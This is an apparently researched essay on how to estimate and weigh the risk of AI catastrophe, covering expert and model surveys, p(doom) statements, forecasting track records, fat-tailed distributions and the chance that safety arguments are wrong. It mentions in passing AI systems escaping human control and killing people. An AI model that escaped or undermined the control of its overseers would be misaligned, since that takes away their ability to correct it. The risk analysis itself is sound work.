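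Both surveys predate much of AI's recent progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. People with very different estimates of the risk could share that opinion about policy.

In November 2026, Julian Kauk, a researcher at the University of Jena, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the exact extinction question from the 2023 survey. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than that of the researchers surveyed in 2023. Kauk doubts that the models' answers are independent judgements. The models probably learned from much the same text, including published polls of experts, and 18% of their explanations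 mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Their agreement therefore adds little to the evidence from those polls.

More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This pattern is harder to explain as models repeating other people's estimates. Kauk raises the possibility that newer models are beginning to understand their own abilities, but says his results do not show this. The estimates from the four models in AIRO may not be independent either, since those models can look up other people's estimates before giving their own.

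### The p(doom) figures of September 2026

People who work on AI often call their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term reached a much wider public on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, after three years there and at its rival OpenAI. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that he had heard them express fears in private that they toned down for the press. Two days later, his post had 24 million views (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). He also accused the industry of failing to grasp the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence (Chivers, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

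Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, gave no percentage but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

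*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects other estimates. Elon Musk has said about 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said between 10% and 25%. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave 10% to 20% but told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess."

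These people are not a random sample, since reporters are more likely to cover a researcher who resigns in alarm than one who thinks the risk is 0.1% and stays at work. Their statements are useful evidence that some people with close knowledge of the most advanced systems are seriously worried, but they don't show how common that worry is. Scribner also points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

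### Why the figures differ

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, while the 2023 question to researchers covers all of the future. The LEAP experts put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100. People also easily get the deadline wrong when they repeat a figure. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Shendruk (2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but then describes it as a chance of destruction by 2030, which leaves a little over four years instead of ten.

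Estimates depend even more on the size of the disaster. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. That is about thirty times the figure for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters said 70%, and the public 35%.

Other surveys used thresholds somewhere in between. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts over several rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business went on as usual. The study counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, a far lower threshold than the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people, used for LEAP's 0.3% estimate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the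 Future of National Security* used a threshold of 10 million deaths. Of the 111 American national security experts it surveyed between April and July 2026, 40% saw at least a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050.

Extinction must be less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity, because it is a much stricter standard. But the 2023 survey also counted permanent disempowerment. If an AI took control of the world and kept everyone alive, that outcome would count in the 2023 survey but not in LEAP's, so neither figure is an upper or lower limit for the other.

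Some of the disagreement remains even when people answer the same question. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the risk from various threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Shendruk reports that in nearly every group, estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0% to about 75%. Specialists in existential risk had the highest median, 4.75%. According to the Longterm Wiki, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and the superforecasters put it at 9%, and the two groups differed most on AI.

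For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Because of how the participants were chosen, the gap isn't typical, but it shows that informed people's estimates for the same outcome and deadline can differ by a factor of more than 150.

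Survey results also depend on who takes part. People who already think extinction likely are more likely to make a career of studying it, which raises the average in any group of specialists. They may also know more about the subject, so their higher figures could reflect either selection or knowledge. Forecasts for a given date also depend on when people expect artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Most LEAP experts expect it before 2100, with a median date of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Someone who doesn't expect AGI for another twenty years has little reason to fear that it will kill a tenth of humanity by 2030.

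### Do the numbers mean anything?

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign." Estimates of extinction can't draw on a record of past cases, as weather forecasts and air safety figures do. When a famous researcher gives a percentage, she argues, the public is trusting a reputation instead of a method, and averaging many such numbers only produces another baseless number. She also thinks talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already causing, such as a fraud in which deepfakes helped scammers take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

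Tetlock made experts accountable for their predictions by having them state exactly what would happen and by when, then waiting to see if they were right. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Harford (2026) explains that this fails for human extinction, because nobody would be around to score a forecast that came true. Even an accurate estimate may be of little use. Harford describes a mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider that people might want it in laptops and game consoles. He doubts that exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to begin a conversation about regulating AI.

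Forecasts of catastrophes short of extinction are also hard to score. Suppose you think the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. If 2050 arrives safely, that outcome had a 98% chance under the first forecast and a 90% chance under the second, so your confidence in the lower figure should rise only from 50% to 52%. Twenty-four years of waiting would hardly help you choose between the two figures, even though the higher one implies five times as many expected deaths.

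These numbers have some meaning, although critics are right that they are not measurements and that a percentage can make a guess look like one. Someone who says 10% is telling you roughly how she would weigh the danger against other things she cares about. The LEAP experts also sensibly give a higher risk when they assume faster progress, which is some evidence of reasoning behind the figures, but not of their accuracy. Harms that AI already causes deserve attention in their own right, but they don't make a catastrophe any less likely.

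The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower argument, that such estimates are too unreliable to inform policy. In a passage Shendruk quotes, they write that forecasters have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. This is a strong objection to setting a tax or banning a technology because a survey came out at 6% instead of 4%. It has less force when all plausible estimates fall on the same side of the break-even probability. The national security survey allowed such a comparison by asking respondents how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was and what level of risk they would accept at most. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their acceptable maximum, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

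### How well forecasters have predicted AI

Forecasts about AI's abilities can be checked much sooner than forecasts of catastrophe. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared eighteen months of progress with what various groups had expected, and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated it (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, because things they predicted for six months ahead took between six and eighteen months.

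Todd himself underestimated how fast AI would improve. He expected it to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, though he was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that level by July.

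In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to such a problem in September 2026. That summer, leading forecasters had given AI only a 5% chance of solving one during the year, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

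Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but both groups have underestimated AI progress year after year. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI models significantly worse at conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. AIRO includes a forecast of this kind, in which its models' estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42 if progress over the next six months is faster than they forecast. That figure deserves less trust than AI's record on ordinary questions might suggest.

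People have been wrong mainly by expecting too little progress, and the LEAP experts expect more danger if progress is rapid, so there is reason to raise their risk estimate. But even certainty about the rapid scenario would raise their estimate for 2050 only from 2% to 5%, still well below Hubinger's 10% within a decade. The rapid scenario is also hard to reach because it includes physical work, and high scores on mathematics problems don't show that it will happen by 2030.

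If the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave low estimates of the risk partly because they expected AI to improve slowly, the record also weakens the case for trusting those estimates. That expectation may have played only a small part, since a person can expect very capable AI next year and still expect people to keep it under control.

Nobody has yet scored forecasts of whether powerful AI will escape control and kill people, and those who predict the technology accurately may not predict its effects as well. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment so far, though they underestimated the systems' capabilities. Company leaders have a good record of predicting AI progress, but this does not show that they are right about extinction, because they can see the next model months before the public does and have no similar preview of a catastrophe.

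Smaller disasters can partly test forecasts of an AI catastrophe. Harford suggests that losses we can observe might tell us something about larger ones, and AIRO forecasts epidemics, cyberattacks and other incidents at several levels of damage. The LEAP experts think there is a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. If it does, they think there is a one in four chance that the event will happen by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 15% by that year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the 2022 tournament also included questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050 so that researchers could check whether people who were accurate early stayed accurate later.

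These tests will be hard to interpret, because a run of small disasters might mean that a large one is coming or, as some of the LEAP panel expect, might frighten governments into adopting rules that prevent it.

### If the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten

The LEAP experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. If a tenth of humanity died in it, each person's risk of death would be 0.2%. It would be unsurprising if this figure were wrong by a factor of ten. If a catastrophe is ten times less likely than the experts think, the risk is 0.02%. If it is ten times more likely, or if their probability is right but the catastrophe kills everyone, the risk is 2%.

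The table applies these three figures to measures from the break-even calculations above, with a life valued at $10 million and no discounting. The figure for the pause is still based on Bostrom's assumption that benefits are immediate, which favours haste.

| Measure | Cut in each person's risk of death needed to break even (percentage points) | Share of the risk to remove if it is 0.02% | If it is 0.2% | If it is 2% |
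|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion of American spending on AI safety | 0.0003 | 1.5% | 0.15% | 0.015% |
| 1% of American GDP a year for ten years | 0.085 | More than all of it | 43% | 4% |
| A one-year pause before superintelligence | 0.75 | More than all of it | More than all of it | 38% |

The $10 billion is worth spending at all three levels of risk if it can remove 1.5% of the danger. Nobody has shown that it can, but a more accurate p(doom) would do little to help decide whether to spend it, and the money might be better spent finding out which kinds of research work. Whether to spend the larger budget, 1% of GDP, does depend on the risk estimate. It cannot pay for itself at the lowest level of risk, would have to be remarkably effective to do so at the middle level, and would need to remove only about 4% of the danger at the highest.

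The estimate matters most when deciding whether to build the technology at all. In Jones's single gamble, a person with a risk aversion of 2 would accept at most a 4.9% chance of extinction in return for 10% growth. The AI researchers' median of 5% would be just above that limit if all of it meant extinction. This person should take the gamble if the chance is 0.5%, but at 50% she should refuse it even if AI also halved the death rate.

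## Fat tails and the chance that the model is wrong

Two forecasters can agree about the likely outcomes and still give probabilities for the worst ones that differ by a factor of millions, with no data to show which of them is right. And when a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the calculation contains a mistake is usually far higher. Both problems are reasons to distrust very low estimates, though neither makes every imaginable disaster worth worrying about.

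### Two forecasts that differ only in the tail

Economists developed much of the theory of extreme outcomes while arguing about climate change. One quantity they argued over was climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2011), in *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared two probability distributions for it. He fitted both to a 2007 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so each has a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. One is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The other is a power law, in which the chance of at least s degrees is:

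13.05 × s^(−2.97)

| Climate sensitivity of at least | Power law | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| 8°C | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 7 in 10 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 3 in 10 billion |

Weitzman's slide lists 0.3% for the normal distribution at 8°C, about ten times what his formula gives. His inputs date from 2007, so the table illustrates tails and is not a current climate forecast.

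At 12°C the two probabilities differ by a factor of more than 30 million. Under the normal distribution, which has a thin tail, going from 11°C to 12°C divides the probability by about 65, and each further degree divides it by more. Under the power law, the same step lowers the probability by less than a quarter. Weitzman calls a distribution fat-tailed if its extreme probabilities shrink more slowly than exponentially, that is, more slowly than if each extra degree divided them by the same number.

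A fat tail can dominate an average. Under this power law, doubling the temperature divides the probability of exceeding it by about eight. Suppose that the harm from warming rises with its cube, so that doubling the temperature multiplies the harm by eight. Outcomes between 12°C and 24°C would then add about as much to the expected harm as outcomes between 6°C and 12°C, and so would outcomes between 24°C and 48°C. Each further doubling would add a similar amount, so the total would grow without limit. Under the normal distribution, outcomes above 8°C would contribute less than 1% of the expected harm.

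Weitzman also estimated roughly how much income people should give up to avoid extreme warming. If greenhouse gases reached 2.5 times their pre-industrial level, the chance of at least 10°C of warming would be 3.2% under the fat-tailed power law and 0.08% under the thin-tailed normal distribution. He treated 10°C as the death of the planet, a step he called crazily tentative, and valued avoiding it at 200 years' income per person. On these assumptions, each person should give up 6.4 years' income to remove this risk under the power law, but only about two months' income under the normal distribution. He did not discount for the centuries that such warming would take.

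At some temperatures, the thin-tailed curve gives the higher risk. For the same level of greenhouse gases, it gives a 29% chance of at least 5°C of warming, compared with 25% on the power law. Probabilities have to add up to one, so a curve with more weight in the far tail has less elsewhere.

### The dismal theorem

The two curves agree on ordinary outcomes, so nobody can tell them apart by looking at those outcomes. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this ignorance itself makes the tail fat.

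His argument concerns C, people's consumption about two centuries from now as a share of today's, after subtracting climate damage. Weitzman puts the worth of an extra unit of consumption at C^(−γ), where γ is the same measure of risk aversion that Jones used. With γ = 2, people who have lost 99% of their consumption value an extra unit 10,000 times as much as people do today. The average of this value over all possible futures determines how much we should give up now to provide one more unit then. The argument runs as follows:

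1. Suppose the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution with mean μ, and we know its spread, s. Leaving aside impatience, the average value of an extra unit is exp(−γμ + γ²s²/2), which is finite. Ruinous losses are so rare that they hardly affect it.
2. In fact we don't know s. We have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, and any limited record leaves some small chance that the true spread is very large.
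3. An honest forecast therefore averages over all the values that s might have. Mixing narrow bell curves with wide ones produces a distribution that looks almost normal in the middle but has a power-law tail.
4. In that tail, the value of an extra unit grows faster than the probability shrinks. Say the probability falls with the tenth power of the loss, measured in logarithms. When consumption drops from a hundredth of today's level to a ten-thousandth, the logarithmic loss doubles. The probability falls by a factor of about 1,000, but an extra unit becomes 10,000 times as valuable. At the next doubling the probability falls by 1,000 again, while the value rises by a factor of 100 million. The average is infinite.

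More data would replace the tenth power with a higher one, but the value of an extra unit would still eventually grow faster than the probability shrinks. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means that people today should sacrifice almost everything to make the distant future slightly safer.

Weitzman did not take the infinite answer literally. To get a finite one, he assumed a floor below which consumption cannot fall, and tied that floor to the value people put on the survival of civilisation. If that value is 1,000 times annual consumption and γ is 2, people should pay about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If the value is 100 times annual consumption, roughly what studies find for an individual life, the same formula gives 33%. The answer is now finite, but it depends on a number that nobody knows how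 to choose. Weitzman concluded that the vaguer our knowledge of a possible catastrophe, the harder it is to justify leaving it out of the analysis.

He thought the theorem might apply to a few other dangers, including pandemics and "runaway computer systems", but he considered climate change more worrying than any of these. He worried much less about asteroids, because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit the Earth.

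### Putting a limit on the loss

The MIT economist Robert Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts that the tail may be fat but denies that extra consumption can become infinitely valuable, even to someone with almost nothing. Having nothing to consume usually means death, but people do not pay unlimited sums to avoid a small risk of dying.

In his simple model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of today's level. He compares a power law with a thin-tailed exponential distribution, both with about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. He then assumes that the value of an extra unit stops rising once warming reaches some limit. His formulas give these averages for γ = 2, where 1 is the value of an extra unit today:

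| Warming at which the value stops rising | Consumption lost by then | Average value, fat tail | Average value, thin tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 83% | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| 10°C | 91% | 12.8 | 12.6 |
| 15°C | 94% | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| No limit | – | Infinite | 13.0 |

With any limit, the fat-tailed average is finite. If the limit is below about 10°C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending because it gives a higher chance of moderate warming. The chance of at least 2°C of warming is more than one in three on the thin-tailed exponential curve and less than one in four on the fat-tailed power law. Pindyck therefore thinks economists have paid too much attention to whether the tail is fat and not enough to how bad the outcomes would be.

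In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the Yale economist William Nordhaus makes the same objection using the example of an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. Under a utility function like Weitzman's, deflecting it would be worth the money even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000, but no society would spend that much to avoid so small a risk.

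Nordhaus proposes a test for how much the tail matters. Suppose a city sets a minimum building distance from a fault line by planning for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then repeats the exercise for 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. In most cases the safe distance levels off, even if rare earthquakes increase it a good deal. But if it went from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000 without ever levelling off, there would be no best policy. The dismal theorem describes cases like this, and Nordhaus doubts that anyone has found a real one.

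His evidence comes from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. In a simplified version of the theorem, where the chance of a severe loss follows a power law with exponent k, the average value of an extra unit is infinite only if γ is at least 1 + k. Nordhaus takes k to be about 3, so γ would have to be at least 4, which he considers unusually high. But his estimate of k is 4.2 for all the disasters in the sample and only about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, for falls of more than 70%. If k is 2.4, γ only has to be at least 3.4, which is within the usual range of 1.5 to 4 given by Pindyck. A ruined world also couldn't import food or receive aid from neighbours, as a ruined country can. The history of national disasters is therefore useful evidence about moderately bad outcomes, but it doesn't rule out a fat tail for global disasters.

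Nordhaus also points out that the theorem leaves out policy. If we could not stop the very worst asteroids, they should not affect how much we spend on asteroid defence. Under the break-even rule, an enormous L justifies a precaution only if r is above zero for the outcomes that make L enormous.

Even if losses are capped, fat tails can greatly raise the expected damage. *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (Frank, 2017) describes a study in which the economist Simon Dietz allowed for fat-tailed climate damage but assumed that nobody could lose more than 99% of their consumption. His average estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was between $224 and $445, depending on the assumptions. The American government had used the same climate model and arrived at about $43. Part of the gap comes from Dietz's lower discount rates. His estimates were also very uncertain, with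 the middle 90% of results in the $445 case running from $21 to $1,862.

Pindyck agrees that extreme outcomes should be central to climate policy, and that we should act against a "near-existential and not totally improbable threat" if we can. But he warns against considering each catastrophe alone. If people would pay 10% of GDP to avoid any one of a dozen catastrophes, paying that much for each would take 120% of GDP. They would have to pay less for each, and spend the money where it reduced the danger most.

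### When the safety argument may be wrong

In 2008 physicists were preparing to switch on the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, and some people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had published arguments that this could not happen. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked how much reassurance such arguments can provide. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Anyone deciding what to do needs the probability without that assumption:

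P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. You think there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is. Then:

P(X) ≈ (1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

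The risk is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. A physicist remarked that probabilities at the collider were below 10^−40, and *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) similarly warns that the chance of error in such an estimate is much greater than the estimate itself.

The chance that an argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. Hospital staff miscalculate drug doses 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on getting them right. Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. A safety analysis for an earlier American collider took about 30 steps to conclude that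 one risk was below two in a billion a year. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, there would be a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere.

Ord and colleagues sort errors into three kinds:

- The theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat underground.
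- The theory may be right but the model built from it may leave something out, such as a reaction that turns out to matter.
- The calculation may be wrong. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. A bad argument can have a true conclusion. If you would have put the risk at one in a billion without reading the report, finding a flaw in it should not alarm you. In the example, lowering P(X | not A) from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the overall risk to about two in a billion. The American collider had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety case. The case relied on the Earth and Moon having survived billions of years of similar collisions, but no one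 would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and found a risk below one in a trillion a year, so the collider seems to have been safe despite the flaw in the original argument.

Ord and colleagues were less reassured about the Geneva collider. If we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the physics, with 6.5 billion people alive and one chance in 10,000 that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good grounds for a figure that low. But the physicists had given three arguments, all of which would have to fail for there to be a disaster: black holes should evaporate; if they didn't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge; and if they were both stable and neutral, cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still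 see. If each argument had one chance in 100 of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The failures probably aren't fully independent, since all three arguments depend on some of the same physics.

The formula matters most for tiny probabilities. If an argument gives a 10% risk, a small chance that it is flawed barely changes the estimate. When the estimate is very high, the correction lowers it. Suppose someone argues that AI is 99.99% certain to cause a catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about 91%.

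### Could a nuclear test ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists faced this problem during the Second World War. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could make the air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, setting off a reaction that would spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone. Hans Bethe worked through the physics and concluded that this would not happen. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945. In a 1946 Los Alamos report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller argued that hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could replace it, so any reaction would die out. They still recommended more work on the question, because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were poor.

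If the argument was sound, the risk was practically zero, so practically all the risk lay in the second term of the formula, P(X | not A) × P(not A). By one later account, which Bethe disputed, the physicist Arthur Compton was willing to go ahead only if the chance of disaster was no more than about three in a million. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths. If there was a 1% chance that the argument was flawed, the chance of ignition given a flaw had to be at most about 0.03% to meet the three-in-a-million limit.

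A later test suggests that 1% was not too pessimistic. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They were among the world's best physicists and knew that mistakes could be deadly, yet they had overlooked the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

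But their prediction was wrong by a factor of between two and four, and an error of that size would have mattered to the atmosphere calculation only if its margin of safety had been equally small. When applying the formula, "sound" has to mean accurate enough to support the conclusion. An argument with a wide margin can contain several mistakes and still be sound. A decision-maker in 1945 could have asked how wrong the calculation would have to be for a runaway reaction to occur, and had a separate group look for an error that large. Ord and colleagues recommend both independent replication and a team of devil's advocates. Hundreds of later explosions in the atmosphere have confirmed that Bethe was right, but nobody had that evidence before the first test.

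### One chance in a hundred that AI is dangerous

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that people who dismiss the danger from AI make the same mistake as readers who accept a safety report without asking how likely it is to be wrong. They may have good reasons for thinking AI is safe, but they also need to estimate the chance that those reasons are wrong. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while the agency's engineers put the actual chance at about one in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions, and the crew died on two of them, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

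Price compares AI with commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and thinks the acceptable risk from AI should be lower still. This standard is reasonable for deciding whether a danger deserves investigation, but it is much less convincing as a limit on the risk that society should ever accept, because it ignores the benefits that Jones and Bostrom weighed against the risk.

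The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell puts the argument in its most general form in his essay *Rule high stakes in, not out*, quoted in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). He writes that what matters is "whether any credible model entails extremely high stakes", even if that model deserves only 1% of our confidence, so being 99% confident in a model on which little is at stake should not reassure us.

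Suppose you are 99% confident in a view on which the chance of human extinction from AI is one in a billion. You give the remaining 1% to the view of the worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%. If all of that meant extinction, your overall estimate would be:

(0.99 × 0.000000001) + (0.01 × 0.20) ≈ 0.2%

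At $10 million a life, removing this risk would be worth about $20,000 per person. Halving your confidence in the alarming view would halve the estimate, but changing the reassuring view's risk from one in a billion to one in a trillion would barely affect it.

This reasoning has two limits. First, as Chappell acknowledges, a precaution might make things worse if the alarming view is right, and the high stakes would then count against it. Second, the correction applies to a model's output, not to a credence that already allows for error. The median LEAP expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. That figure should already include the expert's doubts about her own reasoning, so a further allowance for them would count them twice.

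### Probabilities that really are close to zero

The result depends heavily on Chappell's 1%. If you gave the alarming view one chance in a million instead of one in 100, the overall risk would be about two in 10 million, and removing it would be worth only $2 per person. That would not cover even the $10 billion American safety programme discussed earlier, which would cost about $30 per person.

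In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticises what he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. Someone makes a surprising claim, offers little new evidence, and then says that it must have at least some modest probability, such as 1%, which is enough to make the expected value enormous. Thorstad thinks that a strong and implausible claim needs extensive argument before it deserves a probability of that size. He mainly criticises claims about how safe humanity will become and how long it will last. Estimates of the future's value depend on these claims.

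Some probabilities really are tiny. If a thousand predictions all contradict one another, at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1% or more, because the total cannot exceed 100%. A detailed story can also be very improbable even when each step is plausible. If it needs 20 independent things to happen, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about one in a million.

The effect is strongest in large systems. If 100 gas molecules move independently and each is equally likely to be in the left or right half of a box, the chance that all of them are on the left is less than one in 10^30. A room contains vastly more than 100 molecules, so people can ignore the chance that all the air will move to one side. Allowing for errors in our theory of gases doesn't make this a serious risk, because hardly any of the countless ways the theory could be wrong would send all the air to one side. In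 the model-error formula, P(X | not A) is therefore tiny too.

Ord and colleagues give a similar answer to the worry that their formula would forbid every action. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it. There is no known mechanism for either, so the two possibilities cancel out. The chance that a reassuring theory is wrong raises the estimated probability of a disaster only when some plausible alternative theory makes that disaster more likely.

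Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used 1% to illustrate how expected value works, for readers who found that figure reasonable. He objected that Thorstad, in his earlier work, seemed to assume that a hypothesis can be dismissed once it is shown to be probably false. He also denied that sceptics may treat their own starting point as the default and leave everyone else to argue them out of it. Thorstad answered that philosophers hardly need reminding that uncertainty matters, and that they disagree about the probabilities themselves.

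Both objections seem right. Showing that a dangerous outcome is unlikely does not show that it is negligible, and saying "surely at least 1%" is not evidence for 1%. A precise story about which AI system escapes, in which year and by what method deserves a probability close to zero. The broader claim that AI will cause a catastrophe can come true in many ways, so it can be far more likely than any one of them. Unlike the pencil, AI also has a known kind of mechanism for causing one, since people are trying to build systems more capable than themselves and cannot yet reliably control those systems' goals. Half of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 5% chance. Their answers are guesses, but someone who puts the risk at one in a million has to be extremely confident that all of them are badly mistaken.

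## Tiny probabilities of astronomical stakes

Gowers's calculation of eight million expected lives counted only people alive today. Counting everyone who might live later as well can make a reduction in risk far too small to measure seem more important than saving a billion people for certain. Some critics say this calculation is wrong, while others accept it but deny that anyone should act on it.

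### Counting everyone who might live

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. But he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

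Bostrom quantified this idea in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He assumed that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived and whether or not the person already exists. The table gives his estimates, which he regards as lower limits and which assume that each life lasts 100 years.

| Possible future | Lives |
|---|---|
| A billion people at a time on Earth, for a billion years | 10^16 |
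| Biological humans throughout the part of the universe we could reach | 10^32 |
| Minds running on computers | 10^52 |

Even the smallest figure is more than a million times today's population. If only people alive today count, cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point saves about 80 expected lives. On the smallest of Bostrom's estimates, it saves:

10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8, or 100 million lives

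At $10 million a life, that reduction would be worth about $1 quadrillion, more than thirty times what the American economy produces in a year.

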